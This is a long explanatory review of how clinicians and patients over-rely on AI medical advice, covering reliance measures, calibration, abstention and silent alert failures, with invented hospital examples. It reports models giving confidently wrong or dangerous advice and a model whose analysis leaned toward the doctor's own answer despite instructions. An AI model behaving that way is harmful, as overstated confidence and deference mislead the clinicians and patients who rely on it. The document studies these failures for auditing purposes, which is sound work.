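The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy. Participants who saw its misleading predictions got these cases wrong too. A hospital that tested the nurses and the software separately would wrongly conclude that the nurses could catch the software's errors.

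Morey and colleagues' further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, so they don't attribute this to laziness. However, most participants were undergraduates, and none could check on the patient in person or ask a colleague. The largest losses come from the most misleading predictions, so whether a tool does more harm than good depends on how often it produces them. The experiment is strong evidence that people can lose an ability they have shown they have, but weaker evidence about how often that happens on a ward.

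Its comparison with unaided nurses is also better than the more common method of comparing decisions made after right and wrong advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, for example, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may exist because the software was wrong about children who were harder to diagnose.

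### Members of the public and language models

A patient at home usually has less knowledge to check advice against. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

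The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone from the full text of each scenario. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
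| Model talks to a participant | about 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. A model can truthfully answer yes and still leave the person with a badly incomplete understanding of the problem.

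Participants were hardly better at choosing among the models' suggestions than if they had picked at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct.

The models also gave some bad advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The models correctly advised one to seek emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

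The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, so a person who followed a model perfectly would still often have gone to the wrong service. Participants using the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, no better or worse than the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

The participants were judging invented symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or panic. The models are also old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people would do better with them. Their doubt is reasonable, because the models' scores on exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. Patients simulated by a language model were also a poor guide to how people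 would do, because they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models, and all became markedly less accurate when simulated patients gave accounts distorted by cognitive biases. This suggests that patients' accounts remain a weak point, but the study had no human users, so it can't update the figures for real people. The 2024 percentages are best treated as measurements of those three models, but the two places where information went missing are worth checking in any newer system.

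### Two measures of reliance

To learn whether people use advice well, an auditor needs to know what they thought before they saw it. The auditor can then calculate two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas:

relative AI reliance = times people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice / times they were wrong and the advice was correct

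relative self-reliance = times people kept a correct answer against wrong advice / times they were correct and the advice was wrong

Ideally, both would be 100%. In the following invented example, nurses on each of two wards judge whether each of 100 patients needs a doctor, look at the software's advice and then give a final answer. On each ward, the nurses' first judgment is correct for 70 patients, and the software's advice is correct for 80.

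| First answer and advice | Patients | Ward A finally right | Ward B finally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Nurse wrong, software right | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Nurse right, software wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both wards improve from 70 to 80, so an auditor who looked only at the average would see no difference. Ward A's nurses take only half of the good advice and reject all of the bad (relative AI reliance 50%, relative self-reliance 100%). Ward B's nurses follow the software's advice every time (100% and 0%), so ten patients they had judged correctly get the wrong decision.

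The difference matters when the software gets worse. Suppose a fault makes the software wrong about 40 of the 70 patients whom nurses judge correctly, and the nurses don't change their habits. Nurses in Ward A would still be right about 80 patients, and those in Ward B about 50.

Counting how often people switch to the software's answer does not measure whether they were right to switch. Ward A's nurses switch in 10 of the 30 cases where they disagree with the software. A ward with the same switching rate that always switched to wrong advice would be right about only 60 patients. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, also separates measures of trust from measures of reliance. For example, a nurse may report that she distrusts the software but still follow it.

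### Citations that make a wrong answer look settled

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates among 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 written questions. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

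Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases where they were initially wrong and CORA was right (relative AI reliance), and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they were initially right and CORA was wrong (relative self-reliance). These physicians were therefore not copying blindly, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA wrongly disagreed.

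Their use of the advice depended heavily on the citations:

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA's answer was wrong, no passage could have truly supported it, but a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that matters. These physicians read the sources, as a hospital would want, and the sources helped to mislead them.

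The result rests on only 48 decisions in which a physician was right and CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously, in which case the citations had less influence than the table suggests. An experiment that attached supporting, irrelevant and contradictory passages to the same answers could settle this.

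### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

People sometimes catch a machine's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced software that summarised each family's administrative records as a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were labelled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

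The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both versions.

Workers' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the scores on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They were usually right to investigate the underestimated cases, as more than half of the families investigated in that group went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label about equally often, however low the displayed score was.

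They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those given it by mistake. Some of the families labeled by mistake may have needed a visit for other reasons, since risk in the records is only one consideration.

The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong, since a worker who ignored the screen and listened carefully to each call would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases. But workers had not simply ignored the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and a study of past decisions can't establish what each worker would have decided without a score.

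Several factors may explain why these workers resisted bad scores when the nursing students and radiologists did not resist bad predictions. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that call workers could still open the original records, where the information was correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nursing students also had the patients' data. But the call workers also had information from the call itself, which the software lacked. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. Finally, the county expected workers to weigh the score against other facts, whereas a suggested mammogram rating is a complete answer to the radiologist's question.

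Later work also shows that people can combine a score with their own knowledge. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a child protection field experiment in which giving workers access to an algorithm's score reduced harm to children. The score summarised a family's history, and it appears to have helped workers respond to the family's situation at the time.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also reports some reassuring evidence from a hospital trial. The researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted the chatbot's content, and could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the comparison would not detect a few cases in which a physician followed bad advice.

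### Deciding before seeing the advice

If seeing the advice first makes people lose their independent judgement, one remedy is to have them decide before they see it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Their randomised trial used 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the model from the start of each written case. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, and then received the model's opinion and a summary of where they agreed and disagreed with it. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors without AI scored 75%.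 On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's opinion first did 8.9% better.

This result doesn't rule out a benefit from deciding first, because the trial measured average scores with a model that was usually right. The model alone scored 87% in the paper's results section (90% in its abstract), so a doctor who copied its answers, as the nurses on Ward B did, would have scored very well. To find out whether deciding first protects patients, researchers would have to measure what doctors do when the advice is wrong.

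Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that committing to an answer before seeing advice only partly protects people from being misled. All of their physicians gave an answer before they saw CORA's, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Recording a first answer does at least let an auditor calculate the two reliance rates.

Everett and colleagues also found signs that the doctors influenced the model. They had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but its analysis still seemed to lean towards that answer. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore run the software on the case alone and add the doctor's answer afterwards.

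### Explanations, training and other remedies

Explanations do not reliably prevent people from following bad AI advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians diagnosed less accurately when Jabbour and colleagues gave them systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the whole task.

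In the invented hospital, the nurse can check an explanation like "blood pressure 85 over 50 at 02:10" in seconds, while "This pattern resembles earlier cases of deterioration" only gives her another reason to agree with the prediction. But the nursing experiment suggests that even checkable details may not help if they appear next to a bold prediction. The hospital could show the marked data without the percentage, which would probably limit the damage from bad predictions but lose some of the benefit of good ones.

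For systems that cite sources, Chanda and colleagues propose a warning when the search finds only weak evidence, a label showing whether a passage proves the answer or is only on the same subject, and a required check before the user changes an answer. They have not yet tested these ideas.

Training and warnings do not fully protect people from misleading guidance. The students in the prescribing simulation knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made clinicians less accurate even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Accountability may help more, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias.

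A hospital can test any of these remedies on its own staff with past cases. The registered plan for *Trust or Verify?*, a randomised trial with physicians, shows how to set up such a test. Both groups work through the same six cases with ChatGPT-4o, but one group receives deliberately flawed information in three of them. The hospital could give everyone the same mixture of good and flawed advice, apply the remedy to half of the staff, and compare how often each half follows the good advice and the flawed advice. A remedy that makes nurses reject more bad advice may also make them reject more good advice, so the hospital would need to measure both effects before introducing it on the wards.

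## What does overconfidence do, in the system and in its user?

People often decide whether to check advice by how certain it seems. If a system presents its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones, its users lose that clue and may skip checks that would have caught an error. An overconfident system can therefore do more harm than one that makes the same mistakes with less confidence.

### Three kinds of confidence

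Suppose the invented hospital adds a language model that suggests diagnoses. "Confidence" could mean the probability the model assigns to an answer, how certain the answer sounds, or how sure the nurse feels after reading it.

Auditors measure each of these differently. On multiple-choice questions, they can read the probability the model gave its chosen option, if the developer allows access. For free text, they can ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. To measure the certainty shown on the screen, they can ask the model for a number from 0 to 100, or they can score its wording. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of hedging phrases that people rated for confidence and a tool that converts such phrases into scores. For the nurse, auditors ask how sure she is and compare her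 answers with how often she is right.

A model's stated confidence often doesn't match the probability it computes for its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 publicly available models on eight classification tasks. Across individual answers, the average correlation was only 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between how decisive a model's wording is and how consistently it repeats an answer. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to consistency.

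The computed probability can also be wrong, but it is often more accurate. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared both kinds of confidence on 2,487 medical exam questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (lower is better). The computed probability scored better for every model, but for GPT-4o the difference was tiny (0.09 against 0.10).

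A user's confidence in a model's answers can differ from both the model's own confidence and the answers' accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's. UC Irvine (2025), where the research took place, reported that people generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

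The certainty a system displays can affect users' confidence in their decisions more than whether its advice is right. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the system displayed high rather than low certainty, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct rather than wrong.

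### Measuring calibration

When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. To check this, auditors sort answers into bins by confidence and draw a reliability diagram, with average confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

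Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Suppose the hospital's model suggests 100 diagnoses and states only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points too confident |
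| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points too cautious |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11. Because the ECE ignores the direction of each gap, auditors also subtract overall accuracy from mean confidence. Mean confidence is 78% and accuracy is 71%, so the model is overconfident by 7 points overall. This gap is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the second bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the first.

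A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. If 71 of the model's 100 diagnoses were correct and each had a confidence figure of 71%, its ECE would be zero, but the figures wouldn't help the nurse tell which 29 were wrong.

### Overconfidence hidden by the average

A system can also be calibrated overall but badly overconfident about the sickest patients. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for each of 100 patients and is correct for 90 of them. It is correct for 78 of the 80 patients with mild illnesses, but for only 12 of the 20 who are seriously ill. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is correct for only 60% of the seriously ill patients despite its stated 90% confidence.

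In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) found signs of this across medical specialties. They gave six models 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The models' average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

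With 100 questions per specialty, some of the measured calibration error is noise. Even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance if all its answers fell into one bin. The ECE would be higher if they were spread over several. The model may be better calibrated in its best specialties than it looks, but chance is unlikely to explain an ECE of 0.141.

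Boie and colleagues write that an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 means a system makes confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. This doesn't follow, because a system that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has the same ECE without giving any confident answers. To learn how often a system is confidently wrong, an auditor has to count those errors directly.

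Overconfidence tends to be greatest on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, which were 88% confident on average but only 79% accurate. In one task, the models received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and stated their confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the true chances from US life tables. The models stated 34.2% confidence that their guess was within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% confidence that it was within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%.

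Michael and colleagues explain that confidence falls as difficulty rises, but less than accuracy does. A hospital that tests a model mostly on routine cases could therefore conclude that it is underconfident, then find it overconfident on the difficult cases where staff most want help.

### How calibrated are recent models?

The best models in Boie and colleagues' study were fairly well calibrated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063, while the older GPT-4o had 0.127. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration, since Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy (90.4%) but fifth for calibration (ECE 0.094).

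Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 questions from the same medical question bank. They then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted a wrong answer as unsafe if the model stated more than 80% confidence. The table gives results for three of the models.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B |
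|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 82.8% | 78.4% | 49.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 80.9% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Unsafe answers | 3.4% | 18.0% | 49.8% |
| Chose "insufficient information" after the change | 19.2% | 38.2% | 23.8% |
| Unsafe answers after the change | 18.6% | 42.8% | 76.0% |

On the original questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident and rarely gave a confident wrong answer. After the change, it picked a wrong option more often than GPT-4o but usually with less confidence, so a user who could see the confidence score would have had some warning.

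The test is a little unfair. Removing the right option doesn't remove any information about the patient, so "none of these" would have been a more accurate replacement. The test still shows that models often choose a wrong option when they could decline to answer.

Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, down from 0.141 for Opus 4.5, but 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of research-style question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence in those answers was 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were correct.

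A model's confidence can far exceed its success rate on problems at the edge of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of the conjectures. It tended to give higher estimates to the ones it went on to resolve, so the estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures by how likely the model was to resolve them.

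Using a larger model or a different prompt does not reliably reduce overconfidence. Boie and colleagues found that the full GPT-5 was better calibrated than its smaller versions. But *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, found that larger models were more accurate without being better calibrated, and that no prompting method consistently helped.

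### How confidence disables barriers

Doctors and nurses often have a chance to catch a wrong diagnosis before it harms the patient, by ordering a second test, asking a colleague or making a referral. They have less reason to do any of these when they feel certain.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's model suggests diagnoses for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100. The hospital can display every diagnosis cautiously ("possibly gastritis, other causes not excluded") or confidently ("gastritis, 97%").

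| Barrier | Catches a wrong diagnosis, if used | Used after cautious wording | Used after confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second test | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Question to a colleague | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Referral to a specialist | 90% | 20% | 10% |

When the model words a wrong diagnosis cautiously, the error has a 52% chance of getting past the second test (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), an 80% chance of getting past the colleague and an 82% chance of getting past the specialist. If the barriers work independently, about 34 of the 100 wrong diagnoses get past all three. When the model words the same 100 diagnoses confidently, about 73 do.

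Cautious wording leads to unnecessary second tests, because it also applies to the 900 patients whose diagnosis is right. Staff order 600 second tests after cautious wording and 200 after confident wording. The best option is wording that varies with the chance of an error. If the model were cautious about 80 of the wrong diagnoses and 100 of the right ones, about 42 errors would get through, and staff would order only 272 second tests.

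The size of this effect in real clinics is largely unknown. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of evidence on how AI affects referrals and testing as very low. Even without AI, doctors may be poor at judging when they need help. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, junior doctors wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors already see no need for help in many of the cases they get wrong, and an overconfident system would make this more common.

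There is better evidence that AI changes how sure people feel. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed a described illness and then heard an AI system's recommendation. When it contradicted them, they switched in 148 of 324 cases, and those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in their own. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose substantially. Agreement is dangerous when the person and the system are both wrong, because the person has even less reason to see a doctor. A trainee doctor interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described "a false sense of security" when a model's output matched their own idea.

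Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

If false certainty discourages checking, displaying the system's uncertainty should encourage it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 US adults who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong, and could open links or search the web. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading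 on uncertain words.

| Uncertainty display | Correct | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| One score | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. A score for each step made them less sure of their answers, yet they also checked less. With these scores, 31.8% clicked links, compared with 55.7% with no display, and 24.7% searched the web, compared with 34.2%. Elsewhere, the paper gives much lower figures for link clicks, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

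Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores for each step let people judge the answer without outside sources. If so, people judged it no better than before. But people who saw no uncertainty checked more and were not significantly more accurate, so checking did little to prevent errors on these questions. The displays might help more where a quick check can settle the question, such as a second blood pressure reading.

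Confidence displays also fail to improve decisions when the same cases are hard for both the user and the system. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which confidence scores made people accept more high-confidence recommendations and fewer low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases.

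Some wording does seem to help users judge a model's answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites one study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to verify an answer, and another in which first-person expressions of doubt made people rely less on wrong suggestions. UC Irvine reports that Steyvers and colleagues changed a model's explanations in ways that could help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

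By contrast, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites work in which presenting a model as more confident than it was improved people's accuracy. This can happen when the model is usually better than its users, because they follow it more often when its confidence is exaggerated. They would also follow more of its errors, and average accuracy can hide those errors, as it did for the nurses on Ward B.

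### When the system declines to answer

A system can also abstain by giving no answer when its confidence is below a set level. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces abstention to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived rules for weighing the loss from an error against the loss from rejecting a case. In the simplest form of these rules, the system should decline when the chance of an error times the resulting loss is greater than the loss from declining. If an error is five times as bad as sending the case to a doctor, the system should decline whenever the chance of an error is above 20%.

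This rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. In the two-bin example, the hospital's model would answer the 60 cases where its confidence is 90%, because that implies a 10% chance of error. The actual chance is 25%, so it should decline them.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the trade-off with two measures:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

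risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Lower coverage usually reduces risk, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the system's low-confidence answers are the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose the hospital compares its model with an equally accurate one, and each declines its 40 lowest-confidence cases.

| | Hospital's model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 60 high-confidence answers | 45 | 57 |
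| Correct among the 40 low-confidence answers | 26 | 14 |
| Risk when it answers everything | 29% | 29% |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 25% | 5% |

By abstaining, the hospital's model avoids 14 wrong answers but gives up 26 correct ones, while the second model avoids 26 wrong answers and gives up 14 correct ones. Abstention therefore makes the second model much safer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares methods at the same coverage, since a system could otherwise reduce its risk just by declining more often.

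Giving a model the option to abstain can fail to make its answers more accurate. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gave language models medical questions with and without that option. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 47.8% when it had to answer. With the option, it abstained on 22.2% of questions and scored 37.2%. If that score counts abstentions as wrong, the model answered about 48% of the remaining questions correctly, no better than without the option.

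Even well-chosen abstentions help only if somebody handles the declined cases. Suppose the hospital's model declines 40 cases in a night and the doctor on call can review 15. The other 25 patients wait until morning, although the model would have been right about roughly 16 of them. The model's measured risk has fallen from 29% to 25%, but patients wait longer for treatment. An auditor should therefore track what happens to the declined cases and count any harm from the delay.

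These cases may be hard for the doctor too. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for a disease of the gullet with AI assistance. When they wrongly changed a decision to follow the AI, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's predictions were often unstable. If a system declines mainly the cases that also confuse doctors, a hospital can't assume the reviewing doctor will be as accurate as usual. It may need to send those cases to a specialist or order another test.

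### Too much hedging

Warning users about every suggestion may not protect them from overconfidence. Suppose a hospital's model adds "this may be wrong, please check" to all 100 of its suggested diagnoses, though 71 of them are right. A nurse may soon stop reading the warning, as with frequent false alerts, and she then has no more protection than if the model had sounded certain every time.

Hedging can also make people reject good advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's suggestions, but no more accurate. The review of teleconsultation describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat in which the AI's recommendations were always correct. Clinicians' average trust was 4.65 when the screen described the AI's performance and 4.95 for a familiar scoring rule. Familiarity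 may explain some of that difference.

Underconfidence also makes abstention wasteful. The models were underconfident on the easiest version of Michael and colleagues' life expectancy task, so a rule to abstain below 85% confidence would have discarded many good guesses.

A hospital can find out whether a system's hedges are useful by comparing the error rate of its hedged answers with that of the rest. If 40% of hedged answers are wrong and 5% of the others are, nurses have good reason to check the hedged ones first. If the two rates are the same, training nurses to heed the hedges would only add to their work.

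## What happens when the system stays silent and action was needed?

A nurse can question an overconfident diagnosis, but when the system stays silent she has no output to check. Whether the patient is harmed then depends on somebody noticing the problem without the system's help.

### Four forms of silence

In the simplest case, an alert doesn't fire. At the invented hospital, ten patients deteriorate with scores below the threshold, and the nurse's screen looks the same for them as for the 855 stable patients.

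Advice can also leave out a vital step, such as a blood test to check that the patient's kidneys can cope with a recommended drug.

If a data feed stops delivering laboratory results, the software may calculate scores from yesterday's results, or from pulse and blood pressure alone. The software still produces some alerts, so staff have no obvious reason to suspect a fault.

Finally, a user can take the lack of a warning as an all-clear. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient sees no alert and decides that he can wait until her next round. (A person can also stay silent by not calling for help, which is a failure of escalation.)

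| Form of silence | What the nurse sees | What the alert log contains |
|---|---|---|
| No alert fires | Nothing unusual | Nothing |
| Advice omits a vital step | A plan that looks complete | An alert, probably marked "accepted" |
| A data feed stops | Old scores, or fewer alerts | Fewer entries than usual |
| Nurse takes silence as an all-clear | Nothing unusual | Nothing |

### Why logs and complaints miss them

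The hospital can use the alert log to calculate how many alerts were true, how quickly nurses answered them and how many they overrode. It can't calculate sensitivity, because the log doesn't include the patients the system missed.

The figures in the log can improve as the system gets worse. Suppose the laboratory feed stops and the alert fires for 60 patients instead of 135, and 25 of those 60 are deteriorating. The share of true alerts rises from 30% to 42% and nurses have fewer interruptions, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%.

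People can complain about a missing warning only if they know there should have been one. A nurse who responds to an alert and finds the patient well knows the alert was false. If a patient collapses without an alert, she will probably report the collapse, but she may not mention the software because it played no visible part. The patient's family may not know the software exists. In Arkansas, people could object because they knew how many hours of home care they had received, but someone whom a system wrongly leaves off a list for extra help may never hear of the list.

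As a result, the hospital's rules team often hears about false alerts but rarely about missed patients. If the team responds only to what it hears, it will keep raising the alert threshold, and each increase will reduce complaints but lead to more missed patients.

### What it costs to rely on silence

Silence carries some information. Only 1.2% of the invented hospital's silent cases are misses, compared with a base rate of 5%, so a nurse has reason to worry less about a patient without an alert. The danger is that she stops looking for the patients in that 1.2%.

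If the hospital's nurses relied on the system's silence as much as the students in the prescribing simulation did, they would find about 20% of the patients the system missed on their own, instead of 50%. The table shows how many of 50 deteriorating patients nobody helps in time, assuming nurses still act on 70% of true alerts.

| Alert's sensitivity | Nurses find 50% of missed patients | Nurses find 20% of missed patients |
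|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17 | 20 |
| 60% | 19 | 25 |
| 0%, because the feed has stopped | 25 | 40 |

If nurses on a ward that had never had the software found half of the patients who deteriorated, 25 patients would go without help. With an alert at 80% sensitivity, that number falls to 20 even if nurses rely on the alert's silence, so the alert is still worth having. But the hospital would have to raise sensitivity to 92% to bring the number back down to 17. At 60% sensitivity, reliance on silence cancels the whole benefit of the alert.

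An outage is much worse. If alerts stop and nobody tells the nurses, they leave 40 of 50 patients without help, compared with 25 on the ward without software. An outage may last only a few hours, so the actual number would be smaller, but anyone who deteriorated in those hours would be in more danger than if the hospital had never bought the system.

Real nurses would probably find more than a fifth of the patients the alert misses, because a deteriorating patient usually becomes visibly more ill, whereas a dangerous prescription looks the same however long a student studies it. A hospital can check this by comparing how often its nurses find such patients unaided before and after it introduces the alert.

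### Advice that leaves out a vital step

The best evidence on incomplete advice comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how often medical advice from AI could harm a patient. It uses real electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient. The researchers chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and changed details that could identify patients. They also made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right advice.

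For each case, they compiled a list of things a doctor might plausibly do, such as order a test, start a drug or arrange a follow-up visit. The lists contain 4,249 options in total. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9:

- A score of 7 to 9 means that the doctor should do it, so leaving it out is an error of omission.
- A score of 1 to 3 means that the doctor should not do it, so recommending it is an error of commission.
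- A score of 4 to 6 means that the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain.

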